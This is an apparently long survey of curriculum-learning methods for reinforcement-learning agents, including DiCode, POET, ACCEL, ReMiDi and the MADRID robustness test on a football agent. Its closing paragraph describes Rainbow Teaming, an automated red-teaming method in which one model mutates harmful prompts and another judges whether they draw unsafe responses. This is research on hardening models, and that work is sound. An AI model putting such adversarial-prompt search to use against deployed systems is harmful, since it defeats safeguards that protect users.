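A language model can write a level as a program, which can describe a far wider range of levels than a list of obstacle sizes can. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, by Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, applies this idea to the survival game Craftax. In its method, DiCode, each level is a Python program that sets the terrain, the agent's starting equipment, some of the rules and the goal. For example, a program might place a workbench beside the agent, weaken the enemies and make a suit of iron armour the goal.

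To mutate a level, DiCode gives the language model a description of it, along with the agent's success rates on that level and in the full game. The model describes a new level in plain language and then writes the code for it. Unlike ACCEL's random edits, these changes can target a particular weakness in the agent. For example, if the agent can make armour with a workbench nearby, the model can remove the workbench.

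DiCode filters both the parents and the new programs. The agent must solve a parent level at least 50% of the time and any existing children of that level less than 25% of the time. Among qualifying levels, DiCode favours those with high learnability, so a level the agent solves half the time is 2.8 times as likely to be chosen as one it solves 90% of the time. A short trial then removes new programs that crash. The trial doesn't test whether a level is solvable, but later replay favours levels that the agent sometimes solves.

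Mitsides and colleagues trained each method for two billion steps and tested the agents on 1,024 unseen worlds. DiCode's average return was 48.6. The best alternative, the same agent trained on the ordinary game without a curriculum, reached 41.6. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained by the other methods never did.

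The rival curricula could only choose among random seeds of the ordinary game, so their scores don't separate the benefit of a wider encoding from that of a better algorithm. Reduced versions of DiCode are more informative:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.6 |
| Parents chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Much smaller language model | 44.4 |
| Language model chooses only the goal | 42.8 |
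| Language model sees neither the parent nor the agent's results | 41.1 |
| No curriculum | 41.6 |

Restricting DiCode's language model to goals, which narrows the encoding but leaves the rest of the method unchanged, removed 82% of DiCode's gain over training without a curriculum. This tests the encoding more cleanly than comparing the two versions of POET. But the version of DiCode that wrote full programs without information about the parent or the agent gained nothing, so a wide encoding wasn't enough on its own.

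Goals alone are also a very narrow encoding. A few dozen numbers that set starting equipment and enemy strength might provide much of the same benefit without generated code, but the experiments don't test this.

DiCode's levels got harder during the runs. An early level supplied workstations and extra resources for making iron armour, and a level derived from it removed that help and added to the goal. A much later level sent the agent down to the game's second floor. The agent got better at the full game while its average success rate on its training levels stayed near 50%, as one would expect if the levels became harder as it improved. The rate was steady partly because replay favours levels with success rates near 50%.

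The runs don't show whether DiCode would eventually stall. They lasted two billion steps, and Mitsides and colleagues didn't track a count like ANNECS. They point out that the game engine remains a limit. Generated code can rearrange Craftax's creatures, materials and rules, but it can't add entirely new mechanics.

#### Rewriting the agents as well

In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.2, to write both the levels and the policies as Python programs. They tested this on mazes with keys and doors, two-dimensional navigation around obstacles, and a driving simulator. The model generates several altered versions of the latest level, and COvolve keeps the one on which its existing policies do worst.

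COvolve chooses one of its policies at random for each episode, with probabilities that maximize its lowest average result on any stored level. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time on the first level and 20% on the second, while another succeeds 30% and 80% of the time. Using the first policy in 5 of every 12 episodes and the second in the rest gives a 55% success rate on both levels. Either policy alone would succeed at most 30% of the time on its worse level.

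Sygkounas and colleagues report that the levels became more complex in all three settings. The mazes can get harder through larger grids, more walls and chains of locked doors. Choosing the level with the lowest success rate favours impossible levels, so they wrote checks by hand to reject unsolvable mazes. The encoding is much freer than ACCEL's, but the method again needs the kind of domain-specific rule that regret was supposed to replace.

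#### Code wrapped around existing tasks

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach and leaves the underlying task unchanged. It puts generated code between an existing task and the language-model agent that attempts it. The code can change the starting state, block certain actions or hide some of what the agent sees. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the code might first hide the mug in a drawer. The task's original test still determines whether the agent has succeeded, so a mistake in the generated code can't change what counts as success.

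A second language-model agent, the designer, studies five attempts at the original task and writes a change aimed at a weakness it finds. It then accepts, revises or rejects the change based on five new attempts, with up to five rounds of revision. The designer can make tasks easier or harder. When Huang and colleagues asked for success rates between 40% and 60% on 100 household tasks, the share of tasks in that range rose from 6% to 80%.

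In the main experiments, the agent's weights stay fixed. The system turns the agent's attempts into short written advice that the agent can consult on later tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the agent solved 47.7% of held-out tasks without advice, 52.1% with advice from 300 unaltered tasks, and 54.8% with advice from 300 altered tasks.

The gains shrank with each round. By the third round, the agent succeeded in all five initial attempts on about a third of the training tasks, and the designer had trouble making these tasks harder. The designer rejected every change it tried, because the agent's success rate either stayed the same or fell to zero.

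Five attempts can miss small changes in difficulty. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 59% chance of succeeding on all five, so some of the rejected changes may have made a task slightly harder without lowering the measured success rate. The wrapper also can't alter the bug itself, which limits what the designer can do with an easy one. Even so, Python allows a vast range of restrictions between harmless and impossible. The designer didn't find them, which suggests that the limit was its search rather than the encoding.

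## Many specialists or one generalist

By the end of a run, POET has produced 20 agents, or 40 in the enhanced version, each of which trains on one fixed course at a time. ACCEL has produced one agent, which has practised on every level its buffer replayed. A wider encoding gives both methods more levels to work with, but it doesn't change this difference.

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* says that POET's specialists can probably solve levels that are too hard for ACCEL's agent, but that they may overfit to those levels and shouldn't be expected to cope with the full range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* adds two points in favour of specialists. If the tasks are known in advance, one specialist per task should do best, because a generalist may have to sacrifice some performance on one task to manage another. A population may also help training, since it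 has a wider set of behaviours, so some member can usually make progress on a new level.

The first point applies to specialists in general more than to POET, because POET chooses its own levels and its agents become experts on courses that no user requested. The second point repeats the stepping-stone argument.

POET stores a random seed with each level, so an agent might memorise the course. Wang and colleagues reply that training as a whole still covers many courses, because the levels keep mutating. An agent on a hard level has also already trained on many generations of easier courses, and its rangefinder lets it react to the ground ahead. Experiments are therefore needed to show how narrow such an agent becomes.

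### Every agent on the first 80 levels

*Enhanced POET* contains the most direct evidence. Wang and colleagues took the first 80 levels that one run created and solved, and tested each level's agent on all 80, giving a matrix of 6,400 scores. They divided each score by 230, the score needed to solve a level, and limited the result to between 0 and 1, so any score of 230 or more became 1.

Every agent scores 1 on its own level, since the test includes only solved levels. The agents mostly score close to 0 on levels created much later than their own, but have some partial success on levels created soon after. One would expect this if the levels get harder.

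More surprisingly, agents had only limited success on levels older than their own. The agent from level 70 has usually trained on harder terrain than level 10 contains, so it should manage level 10 easily if skills simply accumulated. Wang and colleagues conclude that POET creates no universal generalists. They show the matrix in shades of grey, without percentages, and it covers only one run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

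The way Enhanced POET selects levels helps to explain the result. It prefers levels that change the ranking of the agents, so it collects levels on which agents differ. The same agents might look more general on levels chosen another way.

The transfer rule also doesn't reward an agent for solving many levels. Suppose one agent could score 240 on all 40 active levels, while the other levels' agents each score 280 on their own. The first agent solves every level but never replaces any of the others, because an agent can take over a level only by beating the recent best score of that level's current agent. POET would eventually retire the first agent along with its level.

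A later experiment by Nasir and colleagues softens this conclusion. They repeated the 80-level test on the standard version of Enhanced POET and on two versions whose agents had evolving networks. They ran each agent 30 times on each level and counted an average score below 200 as a failure, a slightly more lenient standard. Early agents again did badly, but late ones did much better on levels they had never trained on. Nasir and colleagues attribute this to transfer, because it exposes agents to more levels. Their best version, which moves only groups of similar networks between levels, generalised better than the standard one.

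They also took the 20 newest levels from each of four methods and tried each method's agents on the 60 levels made by the other three. The best version left only 10% of the levels unsolved. The paper doesn't make clear whether one agent had to solve most of the other 90%, or whether a level counted as solved if any of the 20 agents solved it. In the second case, the agents could together solve a wide range of levels even if each could handle only a few kinds. Each method was run only twice, so even the ranking of the methods is tentative.

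### ACCEL's agent on unfamiliar terrain

Parker-Holder and colleagues measured the generality of ACCEL's agents in the same experiment that graded the difficulty of its levels. The training levels therefore had no stairs. The rivals were PLR and ALP-GMM, the sampler that follows recent changes in performance. These are the success rates:

| Test course | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
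| Gaps | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Rough ground | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Stairs, absent from training | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Hardcore | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| New extremely challenging levels | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

ACCEL clearly leads on every test except the gaps, where its margin over ALP-GMM is well within the standard errors of 0.08. Its agents completed the unfamiliar stairs in only about one attempt in eight, but stairs were hard even for agents that had trained on them in the eight-parameter experiment.

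For the last row, Parker-Holder and colleagues ran each agent 1,000 times, drawing new terrain parameters for every episode, always above all three of POET's thresholds. The 12% success rate is about what the single-obstacle results suggest. If an agent's chances with stumps, gaps and rough ground were independent, the rates in the table would give 0.44 × 0.61 × 0.73, or about 20%, for a course with all three. The expected rate is probably lower than that, because the single-obstacle tests used stumps and gaps below the thresholds for an extremely challenging level.

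It is hard to say how much better an agent could do, because some of the courses may be impossible. If the courses were sampled up to the encoding's limits, some had gaps nearly 10 wide, which perhaps no walker can cross. Others will have been easier than their grade suggests. If only 30% of the courses were possible, for example, ACCEL's agents solved 40% of those.

All these other methods also train a single agent, so the table shows that ACCEL produces a better generalist than they do, but not what an agent gives up by being a generalist. The closest test of that is the eight-parameter experiment, where ACCEL's agent did about as well on the Hardcore course as an identical agent trained only on that course. But the agent trained only on Hardcore had no curriculum and faced a new layout in each episode, whereas a POET specialist has a single layout to master and builds on training from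 a long series of easier levels.

### Six levels that POET had solved

Parker-Holder and colleagues then tried their agents on POET's own ground. They used the charts in the 2019 paper to recreate the terrain parameters of six extremely challenging levels, two from each of POET's three main runs. Each of the ten ACCEL agents made 100 attempts at each setting. The first version of the paper and its second version give the same averages, and the best results below come from the second version and the thesis, which agree:

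| POET run and level | 1a | 1b | 2a | 2b | 3a | 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten agents | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Best agent | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.31 |

Nine of the ten agents solved at least one of the six settings at least once. This standard is easy to meet, because each agent had 600 attempts and succeeded about 18 times on average. None of them solved 2a.

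The average over all six is 3%, a quarter of the rate on newly drawn extremely challenging levels, although both groups have the same grade. The difference may come from the bottom of each obstacle's range, which doesn't affect the grade. Wang and colleagues describe one of the hardest levels from their second run as having very rough ground and narrow, high ranges for both gaps and stumps. If this is 2a, nearly every obstacle on it is large, whereas a randomly drawn level with the same grade can mix large and small obstacles.

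The test is unfair to ACCEL because its agents had a harder task. Each POET agent had to solve only one course, and its deterministic policy then succeeds on that course every time. ACCEL's agents faced 100 different courses drawn from the same parameters, some of which may have been harder than the one POET solved. The choice of levels also favours POET, as it did in POET's own control experiments.

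It is also unfair to POET, because none of its agents took part. Nobody knows how often the specialist from 3b would succeed on fresh courses with the same parameters. A 90% success rate would mean that POET had taught it a skill that ACCEL's agents mostly lack. If the rate were only 5%, the agent would have mainly learned one course, and ACCEL's average of 12% would be the better result. POET's agents didn't attempt the Hardcore course or the single-obstacle courses either.

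Parker-Holder and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their agents are more robust than POET's and therefore more generally capable. The 80-level matrix makes this plausible when one ACCEL agent is compared with one POET agent. But the matrix comes from a different encoding and training setup, and neither paper tests both kinds of agent on the same new course.

### Choosing among 20 specialists

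Even if at least one of POET's specialists can solve a new course, the right one still has to be selected, and that choice can matter more than how good the individual agents are. Suppose each of 20 agents can solve 10% of new courses, independently of the others. Picking an agent at random would succeed 10% of the time, while always picking one that can solve the course, if any can, would succeed 88% of the time. Real specialists with a common ancestry will share many failures, which would lower the 88%.

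In simulation, the obvious solution is to try all 20 agents and keep the best, as POET does whenever it looks for a transfer. This takes 20 attempts per course and works only where failed attempts are harmless. A physical robot that falls into a gap may not get a second try. Choosing an agent by the terrain's parameters avoids the trials but requires knowing those parameters beforehand. Always using the agent with the best average is close to using a generalist, although POET did not train that agent to be one.

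Each ACCEL run produces one agent, so the user has to choose only between runs. On 3b, the best agent succeeded 31% of the time and the average agent 12%, so a user with ten trained agents would still benefit from testing them first. Unlike POET's specialists, though, each of the ten is meant to work on any course.

### Making specialists more general

Wang and colleagues suggested that POET could reward generality directly by creating compound levels, each made up of several ordinary levels, and scoring an agent on its combined results. They borrowed the idea from an earlier evolutionary algorithm that keeps separate places for agents good at different combinations of subtasks. An agent would then have to handle both a gap course and a stump course to keep its place on a compound of the two.

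Much would depend on how the scores are combined, which the suggestion leaves open. An agent that scores 310 on the gaps and 150 on the stumps would average 230, just reaching POET's usual score for a solved level despite failing the stumps. Using the lower score would expose the failure but wouldn't reflect any progress on the better course. Compound levels also take longer to test, and 20 levels can form 190 pairs. Wang and colleagues didn't test the idea.

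The thesis suggests keeping the specialists and merging them afterwards. One option is distillation, in which one network learns to imitate all of them. For the walker, this would mean recording what each specialist observes and does on its course, then training one network to reproduce the actions. Conflicts are likely where two specialists respond differently to similar ground. If one crouches on a flat stretch and another stands upright, a network that averages their movements may do neither well.

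The other option, a mixture of experts, keeps the separate specialist networks and learns when to use each, so it could switch between them halfway through a course. But a switch may leave the new specialist in a posture it never encountered in training, so the specialists would probably need further training together.

The thesis also proposes combining the two methods in a POET-like population where each agent minimises its worst-case regret over its own part of the level space. This would produce a few fairly general agents, and having fewer agents would make the selection problem smaller.

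Generalists can also arise in a population without any merging. *Habitats* (2026) evolves the agents' objectives instead of their terrain, with goals such as forming a run of odd numbers. In one run, a generalist replaced established specialists and the population shrank, but new objectives later restored a broad range of specialists. A second run had a similar turnover later on, while a third kept a mixture of specialists throughout. These are individual runs in a very different task, so they are weak evidence of how often the same would happen with walkers.

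No published work appears to merge a POET population into one agent or to compare POET and ACCEL under the same protocol. Part of that comparison would need no new training if the original agents still exist. Researchers could run each POET agent on new courses from all six settings and on the Hardcore course, reporting the specialists' average performance separately from that of the best specialist for each course. They could then run ACCEL's agents on the exact six courses that POET solved.

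## Which agent failures each method finds and misses

An agent may fail a level because the level is impossible or depends on something the agent can't see. To learn about the agent from its failure, a researcher needs evidence that the agent could have done better. POET gets this evidence by trying other agents on the same level, while ACCEL compares the agent's results with the agent's own predictions, so the two methods expose different failures.

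### Walkers that freeze and walkers that kneel

Wang and colleagues trained walkers from scratch on some of POET's hard courses, and the walkers learned to go forward a little way and stop. At one wide gap, a walker slowly lowered a foot to the bottom and balanced there, motionless, until time ran out. The best score on that course in five runs was 17.9, compared with around 300 for a full run, so the walker had covered roughly 6% of the distance.

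For a weak walker, stopping makes sense because falling loses 100 points. Suppose a walker has one gap left and would earn another 220 points by finishing the course. Jumping scores better than stopping, on average, only if it succeeds more than 31% of the time. If there is instead a second gap where the walker would stop again, so that a successful jump earns only 20 points, the success rate must be above 83%. A beginner is well below both figures, and jumping slightly better doesn't help until its success rate passes the one that applies.

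POET supplied both the course and an agent that could finish it. Without that agent, nobody could have told whether the walker had a bad habit or the gap was too wide. But the walker froze in a control experiment, not in a POET run. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* suggests that the methods it compares with ACCEL may have taught their walkers the same habit, but it doesn't report how often those walkers stood still.

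The kneeling walker's habit was less obvious because the walker still succeeded on POET's flat starting level. When it kept training there without transfers, it reached a score of only 309 after 3,000 iterations. The upright walker that POET transferred back from the stump course at iteration 1,175 reached 349 with the same amount of training.

Both walkers finish the course and earn the same points for distance, so the upright walker's 40-point lead comes from tilting its hull less and using less torque. A test that counted only successes would have missed this difference, because the kneeling walker's 309 points are far above the 230 needed to solve a level. The best possible policy earns at least the upright walker's 349 points, so the kneeling walker's regret is at least 40.

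ACCEL would probably have missed this habit on flat ground. If an agent correctly predicts its score of 309, its positive value loss, which ACCEL uses to estimate regret, is close to zero, even though its actual regret is at least 40. An ACCEL agent might still learn to stand, because it also trains on courses with stumps.

### Near-identical levels as a test of one agent

ACCEL has no second agent for comparison, but its edits produce many near-copies of a level for the same agent to attempt. If the agent solves one copy and fails another, the difference between the two levels suggests what the agent can't do.

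The ACCEL paper shows three edited versions of one maze that look much alike from the starting point. An agent that always turned left could solve two of them without having learned to explore, and only the one with the left path blocked would expose the habit. The paper presents the mazes as an illustration and doesn't report the agent's success on each, so they are not evidence that an ACCEL agent had such a habit.

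Other edits change what the agent sees but not the best route. Parker-Holder and colleagues compare these edits to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the same example. If an agent succeeds less often after such an edit, it was probably relying on an irrelevant feature of the maze.

On the lava grid, a series of edits can make one skill more and more important. One series starts with a direct corridor to the goal, which narrows over several generations until lava fills it and the agent has to find a way around. Another starts with several ways out of the agent's starting point, but lava spreads until the only way out is down and to the right. A third ends with the agent behind a barrier, where it has to move diagonally to escape.

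The narrowing corridor tests how reliably the agent avoids a wrong step. In a corridor one tile wide, an agent that steps sideways by mistake 5% of the time has a 23% chance of touching the lava within five steps. In a corridor three tiles wide, the same agent can walk down the middle and step back after a mistake. The published series doesn't show how narrow a corridor the agent could handle, because the agent was still learning while ACCEL made the edits. Measuring that would require running one saved agent on the whole series.

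A high positive value loss usually indicates a kind of level that the agent can handle, but not reliably. This matters to anyone using the agent because ACCEL produces only one, so there is no other agent to use on those levels.

### Failures that the filters discard

POET keeps a new level only if an agent scores between 50 and 300 on it. The walkers trained from scratch froze early and scored at most 39.6 on any of their five courses. POET would have discarded a new level if its own agents had frozen that early on it.

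The lower limit is even stricter for agents that fall. A fall costs 100 points, so an agent that falls must first earn 150, which takes it about halfway through the course. An agent that freezes needs only 50 points, about a sixth of the course. Discarding the worst failures makes sense for training, since the agent may be unable to learn from them yet, but it also makes POET's list of levels a poor record of what its agents can't do.

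POET's upper score limit can also hide failures. If the flat course had been a new level when the kneeling walker scored 309 on it, POET would have rejected it as too easy. POET could correct the kneeling only because the flat course was still on its list of levels at iteration 1,175.

ACCEL has no fixed limits on the score, but positive value loss is usually low in a maze that the agent never solves. The mazes where the agent fails worst therefore tend to drop out of ACCEL's buffer as well.

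Both methods' records of failures can also go out of date as the agent changes. POET's test applies to the agent as it was when POET created the level, and ACCEL updates a level's score only when it replays that level. After 20,000 updates, for example, ACCEL's maze agent could solve almost all the mazes sampled from its buffer. If an agent forgets how to solve a discarded level, neither method finds the new failure, because neither retests discarded levels.

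Neither method can find failures that occur only under conditions its level encoding can't represent. POET's original encoding has no slippery ground or low ceilings, so POET can't show how a walker would cope with them. ACCEL's maze agent might be helpless if its view went dark, but no arrangement of walls would reveal that.

In a competitive game, the encoding also has to include the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* gives an example with four levels and three opponents:

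| Agent's regret | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Level 3 has the highest average regret of any level, and opponent C has the highest of any opponent. Choosing them separately pairs level 3 with opponent C, which gives a regret of 0.4, but the agent's highest regret is 0.6, against opponent A on level 1. A search has to vary the level and the opponent together to be sure of finding that pair.

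### Regret that no agent can reduce

Some regret is unavoidable, as in the earlier example of two identical-looking corridors. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues describe a similar case with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent can't tell the mazes apart. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing.

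If the agent goes left with probability q, its regret is 2 − 2q in the maze with the goal on the left and 2q in the maze with the goal on the right. Always going left gives regrets of 0 and 2. Choosing a direction at random gives a regret of 1 in both mazes, which is the lowest possible worst-case regret. The maximum reward in an ordinary maze in this example is 0.9, so regret there can't exceed 0.9. A teacher that selects for high regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes.

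The practical scores have the same weakness. In a T-maze, an agent that picks a side at random and correctly expects an average return of 0 beats its estimate by 1 half the time. Ignoring discounting, its positive value loss is 0.5, compared with 0.225 for an ordinary maze that it solves half the time for a reward of 0.9. Learnability also gives each T-maze its highest possible score, 0.25, although the agent has nothing left to learn there.

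Beukman and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions, which trains in rounds:

1. A teacher chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them for a fixed number of steps.
2. ReMiDi sets these levels aside and stops changing the agent's behaviour in any situation that could arise on them.
3. A new teacher chooses the highest-regret levels from those that the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, and the agent trains on these.
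4. ReMiDi repeats the second and third steps, in practice for a small number of rounds, such as four.

In the example, the agent first learns to choose at random in the T-mazes. The next teacher can't use those mazes, so the agent then trains on ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues proved that if every round reaches equilibrium, a new round leaves the regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the worst-case regret on the rest.

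Experiments compared ReMiDi with the robust version of PLR, using exact regret for both methods. When the teacher could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did worse than ReMiDi on held-out mazes. In another experiment, the teacher could blank out the agent's view. PLR trained almost entirely on levels where it did so, and ReMiDi again did better, although PLR's agents still solved many of the test mazes.

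The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 and any other gives −1, but the teacher can hide the answer and multiply both rewards by ten. When the answer is hidden, an agent can do no better than guess, which gives an average return of about −9.7. An agent that knew the answer would get 10, so the regret is about 19.7, and the agent can't reduce it. When the answer is visible, the regret is at most 2.

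PLR trained its agents almost entirely on levels that hid which lever was correct, and they failed even when the correct lever was visible. ReMiDi's agents guessed as well as PLR's when the answer was hidden, and always chose correctly when it was visible. Both kinds of agent had the lowest possible worst-case regret, so that measure alone would not have distinguished them.

Beukman and colleagues also trained four simulated robots to walk while disturbances altered their actions. The teacher could instead choose levels that required an arbitrary action, with no clue to what it was. These are the average returns on ordinary walking, with no disturbances:

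| Robot | PLR | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

These differences are large, but Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to include regret that no agent could reduce. They acknowledge that such regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. ACCEL's mazes contain a mild form of it, because an agent can't always know which way to turn. A wrong turn that wastes 25 steps lowers the reward by 0.1, but the agent can still go back and reach the goal.

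The experiments didn't include ACCEL, but it also favours high-scoring levels, so it could get stuck in the same way, and its edits could fill the buffer with more levels of the same kind. Adding ReMiDi to ACCEL would require knowing whether the agent can tell two levels apart. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their environments, but doing so may be impractical in more complex ones.

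### Hard levels and impossible levels

A failed attempt doesn't show that a level is impossible, because a better agent might succeed, but a single success shows that it is possible if the same actions always have the same results. Feasibility-Guided Exploration, a method by So and colleagues, is based on this difference.

One of their examples is a car that must avoid hitting the car ahead. Each level sets the weather, which limits how hard the car can brake, and the speed at which it is closing the gap. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the distance needed to avoid a collision is v²/(2a), where v is the closing speed and a is the braking rate. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 50. If the car ahead is 30 metres away, the dry level is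 easy and the icy one is impossible, so a teacher that picks the levels with the lowest return would keep picking the icy one.

In a maze, a program can check whether a level is possible by searching for a path to the goal. There is no such simple test for the walker's levels, because what the walker can cross depends on its gait. When POET has solved a level, the agent that solved it is proof that the level is possible, but levels in ACCEL's buffer don't necessarily have this proof.

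Checking whether a level is impossible is often impractical, so Mead and colleagues score every level the agent has never solved as if it were impossible. Feasibility-Guided Exploration instead tries to estimate whether a level can be solved.

The method's classifier learns from both past successes and the current agent's attempts. Suppose the agent has solved a level before but now succeeds only 20% of the time, and half the classifier's examples of that level come from past successes and half from current attempts. The classifier should then give the level a score of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the level still counts as possible. An impossible level has no successes in either source, so its score should be 0.

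The classifier may mistake a solvable level for an impossible one if the agent has never solved it, because neither has any successes. The method therefore spends part of its training on levels the classifier rejects. In a driving task, the agent practised a rare starting position where the car had to overtake through a tight gap, and it learned to do so safely. An agent trained with VDS, a curriculum based on disagreement between value estimates, crashed there.

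This approach is harder to apply if chance affects the outcome, because one success may be luck. Even in So and colleagues' own tests, the full set of possible levels was unknown. They counted a level as possible if at least one compared method made it safe, so the results omit possible levels on which every method failed.

### Searching for failures in a finished agent

POET and ACCEL train the agent while they search for levels. A similar search can test an agent after training ends, and its findings stay current because the agent is no longer learning. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test, called MADRID, which Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, also describes.

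MADRID was used on TiZero, a system that had trained for 45 days to play simulated football with eleven players on each side. A level sets the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. MADRID mutates a level by shifting these positions slightly at random, then lets the teams play for up to 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game.

Like POET's transfers, MADRID looks for another policy that does better from the same start. It compares TiZero with 51 reference policies, made up of 48 versions saved during TiZero's training and three simple programs that come with the game. Its estimate of regret is

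Regret ≈ V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

where V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does. MADRID averages the result over four repetitions. For example, if a reference team scores against TiZero in three of four attempts and concedes no goals, the first term is 0.75. If TiZero never scores or concedes when it plays itself from the same positions, the second term is 0, so the estimated regret is 0.75.

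MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's starting position. Its archive keeps only the highest-regret level for each combination of cell and reference policy, up to 8,160 levels in total. Unlike ACCEL's buffer, it therefore can't fill up with copies of one situation.

On about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a supposedly weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference team scored about 70% of the time, and most of the other attempts ended without a goal. Among the failures were these:

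- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside. From the same position, a reference policy kept the ball, ran at the goal and scored.
- Its players sometimes shot into their own goal.
- Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them. An attacker moving slowly with the ball got past three of them and scored.
- Its attackers shot from narrow angles when they could have moved to a better position, and failed to pass to better-placed teammates.

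The archive alone was enough to find many weaknesses, but mutation helped the search find more serious ones. On purely random levels, average regret was slightly below zero, meaning TiZero usually did a little better than the reference policies. Another version of the search kept the archive but filled it with new random levels instead of mutated ones. It did almost as well as MADRID at first but later fell behind.

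The 90% figure doesn't measure how often TiZero fails in ordinary matches, because MADRID is designed to select bad results and some of its starting positions might never arise in a real game. An attack that would have scored after the 128-step limit also counts as a failure to score.

Some of the selected results may also be due to luck. A reference team with a 30% chance of scoring will score in at least three of four attempts about 8% of the time. A search that tries thousands of levels will find many such results. In the published algorithm, a stored level keeps its score until a higher-scoring level replaces it. Rerunning the final levels with new random outcomes would give a fairer estimate.

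MADRID can also miss weaknesses that TiZero shares with all the reference policies. Most of these policies are earlier versions of TiZero, so they are likely to have some of the same weaknesses. Adding policies trained in other ways could reveal more failures, even if those policies were weaker overall.

The thesis extends the idea to language models with Rainbow Teaming, a method that searches for prompts instead of levels. It sorts prompts by type of harm and style of attack. One language model rewrites a stored prompt, and another judges whether the new version draws a more unsafe response from the target model. The prompts succeeded more than 90% of the time against every target in the main experiments, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Further training on the prompts made the target models more resistant to new attacks, including another round of Rainbow Teaming.
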